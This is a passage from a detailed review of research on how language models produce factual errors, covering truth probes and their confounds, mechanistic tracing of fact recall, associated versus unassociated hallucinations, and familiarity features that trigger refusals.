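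False statements can also stand out because they are absurd. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiments and got almost the same accuracy for Llama-2-7b, 82.8 percent compared with the original 83.0. But they point out that the false sentences include "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", which a language model would be unlikely to write. They built some new datasets by using the model's probabilities to select plausible falsehoods, and others from the model's answers to questions. Their results only partly confirmed the earlier findings, and the probes still generalized poorly to text the models had written.

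Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) compared hidden-state probes with a control that used only the visible answer in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* When models wrote their own answers, ten simple text features matched or beat the probes on new data. They also found that rough automatic marking can create a probe signal. For example, if a marking rule tends to mark long correct answers as wrong, a probe can score well just by detecting length.

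If a text baseline matches a probe, the probe is unnecessary, but the hidden states may still contain a signal. For example, a model that recalls little about a subject may write longer or vaguer answers, in which case the text and the hidden states would both reflect the same weak recall.

### Output confidence

A probe's scores might also just reflect the model's confidence, which anyone can read from its output probabilities. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) tested this on Wikipedia text with a probe that predicts the model's loss on each token, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. In GPT-2, the probe's scores had a rank correlation of 0.514 with the loss. The correlation fell to 0.289 after controlling for the probability of the model's top choice and the length of the hidden-state vector, and to 0.211 after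 also controlling for the spread of the whole output distribution.

Controlling for top probability and vector length removed an average of 60 percent of the correlation across 14 models, with a range of 44 to 76 percent. In the Pythia family, whose members share a training recipe, the remaining correlation was only about 0.10 in models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads, compared with 0.21 to 0.38 in six other configurations.

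These figures concern text prediction, not truth, since a false sentence in the training data can have a very predictable ending. But Carmichael also applied a probe trained on Wikipedia text to question answering. When the probe flagged 20 percent of the answers, it caught about one in eight of the confident errors that output confidence had missed. The remaining signal is therefore modestly related to wrong answers.

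Villuri and colleagues found a different way that a probe can appear to outperform the model. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, and each of the others had a single change that made it invalid. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50 percent. Yet a linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, even on logical structures absent from the probe's training data.

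Most of that information had reached the output. The margin, which is the model's score for YES minus its score for NO, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89 without any training. The model still answered YES every time because every margin was positive. Suppose the margins are 9 and 8 for two valid conclusions and 5 and 4 for two invalid ones. The model answers YES to all four and is right twice, although both valid conclusions have higher margins than the invalid ones. Subtracting 6.5 from each margin would make all four answers right. In the experiment, a correction of this kind, fitted on other logical structures, raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent, and four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. The probe's advantage over the margin shrank from 0.076 in the smallest model to 0.008 in one with 8 billion parameters.

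This explains cases in which a probe beats the model's literal yes-or-no answers, but not the hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues reported. Their measure depends only on how a method ranks right and wrong answers to a question, and shifting every score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged. Their probe also outperformed P(True), an output score very similar to the margin.

### Confident errors

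A stricter test compares right and wrong answers that the model gives with equal confidence. A probe that tracks only confidence should fail to separate them, but one that also detects a signal of correctness should succeed.

Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, came close to this design with FinQA, a set of questions that require finding figures in company filings and calculating with them. Three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters each answered about 6,100 questions. Wang then sampled eight more answers to a question and called the original answer confident if all eight agreed with it. Between 15 and 23 percent of the confident answers were wrong. The table gives AUROCs for detecting the wrong ones.

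| Model | Best single output score | Output scores combined | Probe before the answer | Probe on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

The output scores were token probabilities and P(True), and the probe outperformed the best of them by 0.13 to 0.15 in every model. The gap was largest when the model had found the right figures but miscalculated, or had given the right number with the wrong sign. For miscalculations, the combined output scores reached 0.50 to 0.56, hardly better than guessing, while the probe reached 0.70 to 0.74.

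This is some of the best evidence from model-written answers for information beyond confidence, but the comparison has two gaps. First, eight matching samples do not guarantee equal confidence. A model that gives an answer 90 percent of the time will still repeat it eight times in a row with a probability of 0.43. Second, Wang did not test a detector that reads only the text of the answer. That matters because a probe on a randomly initialized copy of Qwen3-8B, which can supply only surface features of the text, reached 0.625 in a pilot with 800 questions. The pilot was not limited to confident answers, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the baseline for the probe's performance should probably be about 0.63 instead of 0.5.

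The advantage also depended on the data. On TAT-QA, a second set of financial questions, the probe led by 0.06 to 0.12, but each model made only 44 to 74 confident errors, and the uncertainty interval included zero for two of the three models. A probe trained on one set and tested on the other lost 0.07 to 0.16 and usually did worse than the output scores.

### Question difficulty

In Wang's results, a probe that read the hidden state before the model wrote anything already had most of the advantage. Reading the answer added 0.04 for two models and almost nothing for Llama. The model had not yet chosen an answer when the earlier probe was applied, so much of what that probe detected may have been how hard the question was for that model.

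*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested this explanation by comparing a hidden-state probe with baselines that use only the prompt or the question's category. Accuracy ranged from 20 percent in the hardest category to 62 percent in the easiest. In predicting correctness, the probe beat the strongest baseline by 2.4 percentage points overall but did 2.5 points worse on obscure questions alone. Both differences were within the noise, so the experiment shows no clear gain but could have missed a small one.

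The same hidden states were more informative about whether the model would refuse to answer or make something up than about whether its answer was correct. On questions about events after the training cutoff, where all the refusals occurred, the probe scored 9.6 points higher than a baseline that used the words of the prompt. According to the paper, the model decides whether to refuse, so its hidden states must encode that decision, whereas correctness is a relation between the output and the world that the model "need not represent". This fits the possibility that probes mainly detect what a model is about to do, and can detect correctness only where it correlates with that behavior.

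Difficulty does not explain everything the probes detect. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass a text through the same layers repeatedly. Across questions, hidden states from early in the reasoning, before the model had committed to an answer, added little to predictions of correctness based on length, token confidence and question difficulty. But they still separated right from wrong attempts at the same question, where difficulty is identical.

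### Negation, noise and harder tasks

If a probe detects truth itself, changing a sentence's form should not matter much. Levinstein and Herrmann found the best-known failure, on negated sentences, and later work has largely explained it. Poulis and colleagues saw probes rank such sentences backwards at layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but probes at the middle layers classified them well.

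This happens because two directions separate true statements from false ones. One reverses for negated sentences, and the other works for both plain and negated sentences. At layer 7, the direction that reverses accounted for about 38 percent of the variation related to truth, compared with about 10 percent for the general one. The two were equal at layer 12, and after that the general direction accounted for more. In a compatible result, *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* retrained its probes on negated sentences, and they then classified those sentences as accurately as plain ones. The failures on negated sentences therefore came from particular probes and layers, not from a lack of information in the model.

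Other changes to the text made true and false statements harder to separate, even with a newly trained probe. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* tested ten models on statements with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order or translation into French and Spanish, and trained a new probe for each version. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the AUROC on Azaria and Mitchell's sentences was at least 0.96 before the changes and fell as the text became less like ordinary writing. Translation lowered it particularly, although the model's perplexity was no higher on the translated text. Statements based on questions that the model could answer correctly were no more robust than the rest.

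The study did not test natural paraphrases, which are hard to generate automatically without changing the meaning, so it provides little evidence about ordinary rewording. Its results also fit the explanation that the signal weakens because recall fails. For example, a typo in a city's name can keep a model from recognising the city, which leaves it with nothing to compare with the rest of the sentence.

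Even in clean text, truth directions learned from easy statements can work poorly on harder ones. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these statements reached an AUROC of 0.82, but a probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on the five-city lists. With two cities, the model can compare two facts without any real counting. Similarly, at layer 25, a probe trained on sums with one operation scored 0.96 on average on simple statements about cities but did much worse on sums with two or three operations.

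A probe that transfers from sums to cities but not to longer sums cannot just be detecting the topic. It may work when the model can evaluate a statement in a single pass and fail otherwise. However, Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could judge the harder statements correctly, and those statements were also longer. The truth direction also depended partly on the task set by the prompt. When they asked "Is the following correct?" before a statement, the truth directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those found without the question, although probes trained on arithmetic then transferred better to facts.

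### Balanced labels

If probes fail on new data because they learn shortcuts, training data without those shortcuts should produce better probes. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* tries this by adding the word "True" or "False" after each of the model's answers. The probe reads the hidden state at the added word and predicts whether that label is accurate.

| The model's answer | Added word | Label |
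|---|---|---|
| Right | True | Accurate |
| Right | False | Inaccurate |
| Wrong | True | Inaccurate |
| Wrong | False | Accurate |

The four combinations appear equally often, so neither the answer nor the added word alone predicts the label. A short answer, for instance, appears as often with an accurate verdict as with an inaccurate one. The researchers trained probes on trivia questions and tested them on HaluEval and on PopQA, which asks about less well-known subjects. The models wrote their own answers and did not see HaluEval's supporting passages. The table compares the AUROCs of probes with balanced labels with those of ordinary non-linear probes trained to separate right answers from wrong ones.

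| Model and test set | Balanced, non-linear | Balanced, linear | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, HaluEval | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B, PopQA | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HaluEval | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HaluEval | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, PopQA | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The non-linear probes with balanced labels outperformed the ordinary ones in five of six cases, and the average gain across all six was about 0.05. The researchers conclude that models encode a correctness signal that carries over to new questions.

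For non-linear probes, though, balancing does not remove shortcuts as completely as the paper suggests. Suppose short answers are right 70 percent of the time and long ones 30 percent. A probe could classify the verdict as accurate whenever a short answer comes with "True" or a long one with "False", and it would be right 70 percent of the time even on perfectly balanced data. A linear probe cannot build this rule from length and verdict because it can only add their effects. The linear results, from 0.56 to 0.70, are therefore safer evidence.

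The position of the hidden state may also explain part of the improvement over ordinary probes, which read the last token of the answer, while the balanced probes read an added word. When the researchers applied the balanced probes to the end of the answer, they worked for Gemma but were near chance for Llama and showed no significant signal for Qwen. This suggests that in Llama and Qwen the readable signal forms only when the model processes a verdict on its finished answer. As with P(True), the signal may be absent while the model is writing the answer.

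### Signals from the question and from the answer

In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) investigated where a probe's information comes from. They trained probes to detect wrong answers by 12 models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. They then prevented all later tokens from attending to key words in the question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital" in a question about the state's capital, up to the layer that the probe reads. They called a case question-anchored if this changed the probe's prediction and answer-anchored if it did not.

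Two further experiments tested this division. Replacing the key words of the question with those from another question changed the probe's prediction much more often in question-anchored cases than in answer-anchored ones, and replacing random words had less effect. Removing the question and running only the answer through the model changed the probe's scores substantially in question-anchored cases but hardly at all in answer-anchored ones.

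These experiments show that probes draw on both sources, but they do not prove that two separate mechanisms exist. The criterion would sort any collection of cases into two groups, even if dependence on the question varied smoothly. Luo and colleagues also found two peaks, one near zero, when they estimated how strongly attention to the question affected the probe's loss. But this estimate approaches zero whenever the probe is already confident and right, so the peak near zero does not necessarily mean that the question was irrelevant.

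The division lines up with which facts the models have learned. The models were right more often in question-anchored cases, which also involved more popular subjects, while answer-anchored cases more often involved obscure ones. When a model has learned a fact, the probe can apparently use the link between question and answer, such as the one between South Carolina and Columbia. Otherwise, the probe has only the answer, and may rely on features such as how common a name is or how the answer is worded. Villuri and colleagues could read cues of this kind from the text without access to the model. All of the interventions measured changes in the probe's prediction, so they do not show whether the model uses either source of information when it answers.

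### The signal that remains

A real but modest signal remains after the controls. The non-linear probes with balanced labels averaged 0.67 on new question sets, so they ranked a right answer above a wrong one about two times in three. On confident financial answers, the probe had a larger lead over the output scores, about 0.15, but this lead was specific to the task, and at most 0.04 of it came from reading the answer. None of these experiments controlled for wording, confidence and difficulty together, so even these figures may be too high.

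Most of this signal could come from differences in how well a model recalls the relevant facts or how hard the question is for it. That would fit the view that the same components produce right and wrong answers in different states. The best evidence for a signal beyond these comes from comparisons in which recall or difficulty should differ little, such as those using right and wrong attempts at the same question, or miscalculations that the model repeats consistently. A probe that relies on weak recall would probably still miss errors caused by misleading associations, such as "born in Chicago".

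## Tracing the recall of facts in right and wrong answers

Experiments that block or replace parts of a model's computation can test whether it reaches the wrong answer "born in Chicago" by the same steps as a correct one. Researchers first used these experiments to trace correct answers, and later to trace wrong ones.

### Three steps from subject to answer

Geva and colleagues studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the largest GPT-2 model and GPT-J complete correctly with "Apple". They describe recall in three steps.

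In the early layers, feed-forward blocks enrich the hidden state at the subject's last token, here "Music", with facts about the subject. The researchers observed this with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to a hidden state from an earlier layer to produce a ranking of words. For "Iron Man", the words "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark" ranked near the top. In later layers, close to half of the 50 highest-ranked tokens for a subject appeared in Wikipedia passages about it. Disabling early feed-forward blocks cut this share by about 88 percent, while disabling attention cut it by less than 30 percent.

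Attention in the middle layers then carries information to the final token, first about the relation ("is owned by") and then about the subject. Blocking the flow from the relation lowered the answer's probability by 35 to 45 percent, and blocking the flow from the subject lowered it by up to 60 percent.

Finally, attention heads in the upper layers extract the requested fact. For 68 percent of the prompts, the model's answer already ranked first in the output of at least one attention layer, as read through the logit lens. In the subject's hidden state, the same answer ranked about 1,000th on average, so attention was selecting it from many candidates.

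Models differ in which components they use to recall facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that GPT-2 XL and a Llama model relied mainly on early feed-forward blocks, while a Qwen model and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen also relied heavily on early attention.

Not all correct answers come from recall. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have stored the fact, or it may associate Swedish-sounding names with Sweden. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined 1,209 prompts used in earlier tracing work, all of which GPT-2 XL completes correctly. They judged that 510 probably involved such shortcuts and that 365 concerned facts too obscure for the model to have memorised.

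They then built separate sets of prompts for exact recall, shortcuts and guesses. The shortcut prompts used invented names, so the model could not have memorised anything about them. In exact recall, feed-forward blocks in the middle layers were important, as earlier work had found. In shortcuts and guesses, late feed-forward blocks at the final token were critical. Different components can therefore produce answers, but they do not divide into one set for correct answers and another for incorrect ones. For example, the shortcut of inferring a person's country from a Swedish name gives the right answer for Lindgren but the wrong one for someone with a Swedish name who was born in Minnesota.

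### Contributions that add up

Extraction is less selective than the three-step account suggests. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, calculated how much each component of Pythia-2.8B adds to the score of each candidate word. This is possible because the final hidden state is a sum of what all the components wrote. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", they found four kinds of contribution:

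- *Subject heads* read "Colosseum" and raise words connected with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- *Relation heads* read "country" and raise the names of many countries.
- *Mixed heads* read both and do some of each.
- *Feed-forward blocks* at the final token raise the names of many countries.

"Italy" wins because it gains from every source, although most of the sources would not select it alone.

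Subject heads raise the scores of the same words even when the prompt requires something else. One head raised the score of "basketball" on the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Chughtai and colleagues call this misfiring, and it suggests how a model could produce "born in Chicago". The scores below are invented.

| Contribution to the score | Chicago | Honolulu | Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
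| Components that read "Obama" | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Components that read "city" | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Components that combine "Obama" and "born" | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 6.5 | 4 |

The model answers "Chicago" because its total is slightly higher. If the last group had added 3 to "Honolulu", the total would have been 8 and the answer would have been right. If the prompt instead asked where Obama taught, the first two rows could stay the same and "Chicago" would be correct. No component is specific to the error in this example. However, Chughtai and colleagues studied only prompts where the correct answer was among the model's top ten candidates, usually in first place, so they did not show that real errors arise this way.

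*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) found the same additive pattern in facts that change over time, such as who holds an office. It reports that a year in the prompt affects the answer by two routes. One adjusts the subject's hidden state to the year, and the other carries the year directly to the final token. Their contributions add up, and the model uses both for most queries.

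### Stored facts against the prompt

A false statement in the prompt can also override a stored fact. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, tested GPT-2 small on 10,000 prompts of the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model had completed all of these facts correctly without the false sentence, but it preferred the false word in 96 percent of cases when the sentence was included.

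In the early layers, the logit lens showed "Apple" most strongly at the subject and "Google" at the position where that word appeared. Attention then wrote both to the final position, and "Google" scored higher in the later layers. The heads that favoured the fact mainly attended to "Google" and lowered its score, and did little to raise the score of "Apple".

These heads apparently suppress copying in general rather than promote truth, which helps when the prompt is false and does harm when it is true. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) tested whether they promote truth by putting the true word in the prompt instead of the false one. With the same heads strengthened tenfold, GPT-2 gave the true answer less than 70 percent of the time.

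In *From Architecture to Output* (2026), models that use attention repeated a planted falsehood on 93.5 to 100 percent of 31-line prompts, even though they knew the correct facts. Mamba, a design without attention, did so less often. On obscure questions with no planted falsehood, Mamba and an attention model trained on the same data each answered only 3 of 200 correctly. Attention may therefore matter much more for copying errors than for gaps in knowledge, though scores this low could hide a modest difference between the two models.

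### Early and late failures

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) were among the first to trace wrong answers through the steps of recall, in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*. They tested Llama-2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on prompts that ask for a single fact, and applied the logit lens to the feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token. If the right answer ranked in the top 1 percent of the vocabulary in at least one layer, they attributed the error to extraction, meaning the model had retrieved the answer but failed to select it. Otherwise they attributed it to enrichment, meaning the model had retrieved too little about the subject.

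Extraction errors made up 78 percent of the total for Llama-2, 70 percent for Pythia and 33 percent for GPT-J. These shares may be too high, because the test is easy to pass by chance. A token with a random rank in each of 32 independent layers would have about a 28 percent chance (1 − 0.99³²) of reaching the top 1 percent at least once. Real layers are not independent, but a plausible answer, such as a city when the prompt asks for one, is more likely than a random token to rank highly.

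The researchers next added noise to the subject until the model preferred the right answer. They then swapped the outputs of individual components between the original and noisy runs. Early feed-forward blocks had the largest effect on enrichment errors, and late attention had the largest effect on extraction errors.

In extraction errors, the subject was strongly associated with the right answer (1.17 on a measure based on the model's input vectors) but even more strongly with the wrong one (1.69). In enrichment errors, both associations were weaker, at 0.47 and 0.81. Noise failed to correct 86 percent of enrichment errors but only 45 percent of extraction errors, which suggests that the model was often close to giving the right answer in extraction errors. Yu and colleagues also write that the model is less certain when it makes enrichment errors, but their figures suggest the opposite,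 since average entropy was slightly lower for enrichment errors (4.54) than for extraction errors (4.76).

In both kinds of error, late attention favoured the right answer less than it did in correct answers. This is close to true by definition, since a model errs when the right answer's score is too low. Measuring the difference also requires knowing the right answer, so it can't be used to warn of an error. The same reservation applies to part of *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (2024), which studied facts that a model states correctly under some prompts and wrongly under others. Across the layers, the right answer reached the top rank 78 percent of the time when the output was correct and 30 percent when it was wrong.

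Two behavioural studies support the idea that many errors involve facts the model has stored. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tested 16 open models by supplying only the first token of the right answer. On English questions with multi-token answers, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors, while random, incorrect and generic first tokens did not help. The right first token also narrows the choice, so some of the corrected answers may be better guesses rather than recalled facts. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, failures to recall encoded facts accounted for more than 70 percent of GPT-5.2's errors. Reversed questions are one source of such failures. The additive account suggests that this is because heads that read "Oasis" and make a club's name more likely do not help when the prompt names the club and asks for the band.

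### Associated and unassociated hallucinations

Cheang and colleagues compared the processing behind right and wrong answers. In each of 12,293 prompts, they asked LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. The models answered with greedy decoding. The two "Chicago" completions only illustrate the researchers' idea, since none of the test prompts asked for a city.

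For every wrong answer, the researchers blocked attention to the subject's tokens and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. If *P* is the distribution before blocking, *Q* the distribution after it and *M* their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JS = ½ Σ *P* ln(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* ln(*Q*/*M*)

Suppose blocking changes the probabilities of Chicago, Honolulu and New York from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The divergence is then about 0.16. It would be 0 if the probabilities had not changed, and ln 2 (about 0.69) if the two distributions had no tokens in common.

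Cheang and colleagues used the average divergence for correct answers as a threshold. They called an error with a higher divergence an associated hallucination, because the answer depends strongly on what the model has stored about the subject. They called the other errors unassociated. The table gives the counts for LLaMA-3-8B and the shares among subjects whose Wikipedia pages have the fewest and the most views.

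| Type of answer | Number | Least-viewed subjects | Most-viewed subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | 5% | 52% |
| Associated hallucination | 1,406 | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated hallucination | 7,381 | 94% | 34% |

Associated hallucinations made up 16 percent of all errors but 29 percent of errors about the most-viewed people. A test set full of obscure names will therefore contain few associated hallucinations, even if they are common in everyday use.

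The researchers then tested three interventions at each layer: corrupting the subject's hidden states, blocking attention from the final token to the subject, and corrupting the final token's hidden state. These interventions mattered at much the same layers for correct answers and associated hallucinations, but their effects were considerably weaker for unassociated hallucinations.

Measurements made without any intervention showed a similar pattern. The subject's hidden-state vectors were about as long for associated hallucinations as for correct answers, but about 5 percent shorter for unassociated ones in layers 10 to 15. At layer 25, the final hidden states had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 among unassociated hallucinations, but only about 0.2 within each of the other two groups. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) When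 a model retrieves little about a person, the final state apparently reflects mainly the wording of the prompt, which many prompts share. When it retrieves a lot, the states vary more because the people differ.

### How the sorting rule affects the result

Part of this agreement follows from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They labeled an error "associated" when blocking attention to the subject changed the output, so blocking it again will have a large effect. They acknowledge this and offer the interventions on the hidden states of the subject and the final token as independent checks.

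Those checks are only partly independent. Attention passes on information from the subject's hidden state, so an answer that changes when attention is blocked will usually also change when that state is corrupted. The vector lengths and page views are better evidence, because neither depends on how the output changes under intervention. In both models, the subject's hidden states also aligned less well with the early feed-forward weights in unassociated hallucinations than in associated ones. This further supports the distinction, since weaker alignment is what one would expect if the model had learned less about the people in the unassociated cases.

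The threshold is also a problem because it divides only the errors. It is an average over correct answers, so some of them must fall below it, but these stay in the "correct" group. Errors that depend strongly on the subject are therefore compared with correct answers of every kind, including lucky guesses. Dividing the correct answers by the same threshold would show whether those that depend weakly on the subject look like unassociated hallucinations.

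The rule also tends to select confident errors. If a model spreads its probability over many names, it may still do so when the subject is blocked, which would make the measured change small. This selection could explain some of the confidence that Cheang and colleagues observe in associated hallucinations.

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) avoids the circularity by grouping questions without looking inside the model, based on how often the names in the question and answer occur together. As this association grew stronger, the model rated its confidence higher and repeated its answer more consistently, even when it was wrong. Every detection method in the study performed steadily worse, and most were barely better than chance in the group with the strongest associations. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) linked hallucinations by the open model Olmo-7B to particular parts of the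 prompt, and traced the associations between those parts and the wrong words to the model's training text.

### Detectors and refusal training

Cheang and colleagues next tested how well detectors catch each kind of error. They trained the detectors on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind and tested them on 200 of each. These are the average AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B.

| Detector | Associated | Unassociated |
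|---|---|---|
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Subject's hidden state | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Final token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |

Agreement among five sampled answers did no better, scoring 0.62 for associated hallucinations and 0.84 for unassociated ones. At a moderate threshold, the best probe caught 60 percent of associated hallucinations but also flagged 32 percent of correct answers. For unassociated hallucinations, it caught 87 percent and flagged fewer than 8 percent of correct answers.

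The best probe's score of 0.69 is clearly above chance, so associated hallucinations are not identical to correct answers inside the model. The probe could be detecting correctness, or it could be detecting the type of question, if associated hallucinations are more common for, say, questions about spouses than questions about fathers.

The position of the probe may matter too. Cheang and colleagues appear to have read the model's state just before the answer, whereas Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signal on the answer itself. A probe on the answer can also use the link between question and answer, as in Luo and colleagues' question-anchored cases. A model might therefore produce "Chicago" by ordinary recall, and its state one token later might contain better evidence that the answer is wrong.

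Cheang and colleagues also tried to teach LLaMA to refuse. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 errors paired with refusals and 1,000 unchanged correct answers, using one kind of error at a time. After training on unassociated hallucinations, it refused 82 percent of new prompts of that kind. After training on associated ones, it refused only 33 percent of new associated cases and 23.5 percent of unassociated ones.

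The model that had learned to refuse unassociated hallucinations also refused 28 percent of associated ones, which were left out of the training, and 29.5 percent of prompts it had previously answered correctly. It therefore treated associated hallucinations much like correct answers. This result does not depend on a probe, although the groups still come from the same sorting rule.

### Tracing studies that find a difference

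Other studies report differences between correct and incorrect recall, but few separate associated from unassociated errors. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) grouped internal features into modules and measured how strongly the modules' activity was linked. In wrong answers to short factual questions, retrieval modules remained active, but links between some of them were weaker than in truthful answers. The continued activity fits the finding that errors can use the mechanisms of recall. The weaker links suggest that something else goes wrong, but this is a correlation across errors of both kinds, and unassociated errors may account for much of it.

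Two studies of how answers develop across layers point to modest differences between correct and incorrect recall. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* found that information about the output word rose steeply in the middle and later layers when the answer was correct, while wrong answers tended to emerge from shallower layers. This pattern can be measured without knowing the right answer, unlike the right answer's rank. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that the first token of an answer needed more layers than the later ones in both correct and incorrect recall. Multi-token answers needed more layers on average than single-token answers, but only when the recall was correct. The researchers hypothesize that wrong facts take less computation to begin.

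*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) forced models to continue a prompt with either a correct or an incorrect token and compared the resulting hidden states. The states differed in geometry, but replacing the state at any single layer did not reveal a localised cause. Because the experimenters supplied the tokens, the result is better evidence of how a model processes a wrong word than of how it chooses one.

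### Which errors share the route of correct recall

Associated hallucinations are the best evidence for a shared route, because they depend on the same layers and positions as correct recall and the subject's representation is about equally strong. This counts against the *different components* reading for these errors. Since the overall strength of recall is similar, the *different states* reading fits only if "state" includes the balance between competing associations. In the invented Obama example, the error occurs when one contribution to "Honolulu" is 1.5 instead of 3, and a detector could identify 1.5 as too low only if it already had the correct answer.

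Unassociated hallucinations differ from correct recall much more clearly. The subject contributes less, and the model relies more on the wording of the prompt and on which answers are common, as *different states* predicts. Saynova and colleagues' results suggest that *different components* may also be partly right, since late feed-forward blocks matter more when a model guesses. But those blocks should play the same role when the guess happens to be correct, so they distinguish guessing from recall rather than false answers from true ones.

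When a model copies a falsehood from the prompt, it uses components that compete with recall. The same components copy true statements when the prompt is accurate. In all three cases, the components that lead to errors also lead to correct answers under other conditions.

These conclusions come mostly from tests of small open models completing one-line prompts. They may not apply to reasoning errors, for which researchers have traced different circuits, or to current frontier models. Calderon and colleagues studied only the answers of frontier models, so their results don't show whether those models' recall failures resemble associated hallucinations or guesses that follow a weak retrieval.

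## Signals of familiarity and neurons linked to hallucination

A model that retrieves little about a person could decline to answer instead of guessing. Chat models often do decline, so something in them must influence whether they answer. If that part sometimes fails, those failures could explain some hallucinations without any fault in how the model recalls facts.

Researchers have mostly looked for it with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rebuild each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a dictionary of many thousands. Each vector is called a feature, and researchers interpret it by examining the texts in which its weight, or activation, is above zero.

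### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. They then recorded which features were active at the last token of each name and gave every feature a score for each type of entity:

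score = share of unknown entities with the feature active − share of known entities with the feature active

Suppose a feature is active on 80 percent of unknown players and 10 percent of known ones. Its score for players is the difference, 0.70. If it scores 0.60 for films, 0.65 for songs and 0.05 for cities, its overall score is 0.05, because the researchers ranked features by their lowest score across the four types. This rule favours features that respond to unfamiliar names in general. To find features for known entities, the researchers reversed the subtraction.

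The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature was active on the real names "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on the altered versions "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

The researchers steered the chat version of the model by adding a feature's vector to its hidden states, starting at the end of the entity's name. Adding the unknown-entity feature made the model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had otherwise declined to discuss. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers altered the weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction. Since the features came from the base model, post-training apparently connected an existing signal to refusal.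 The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The same features also affected recall. Attention heads that extract facts attend more to known names than to unknown ones, and adding the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention even to known names. A familiarity signal might therefore influence both whether the model answers and how much it retrieves.

### A default refusal circuit

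In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how such features interact in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built a more interpretable substitute for the model's feed-forward blocks, using 30 million features, and calculated how strongly the features influenced one another on a given prompt. They then checked the resulting diagrams by changing features in the original model.

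One prompt concerned Michael Batkin, a name the model does not recognise. When Haiku simply continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked the assistant which sport he plays, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him. The researchers explain the apology in four steps:

1. Features related to sport push the model towards naming one.
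2. Features that are active in almost any conversation with a user activate a group of "can't answer" features, so refusal is the default.
3. The tokens of the name activate "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
4. The "can't answer" features outweigh the sport features, and the reply begins with an apology.

When the user asks about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features. The model then answers "Basketball". To test this account, the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question. The model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

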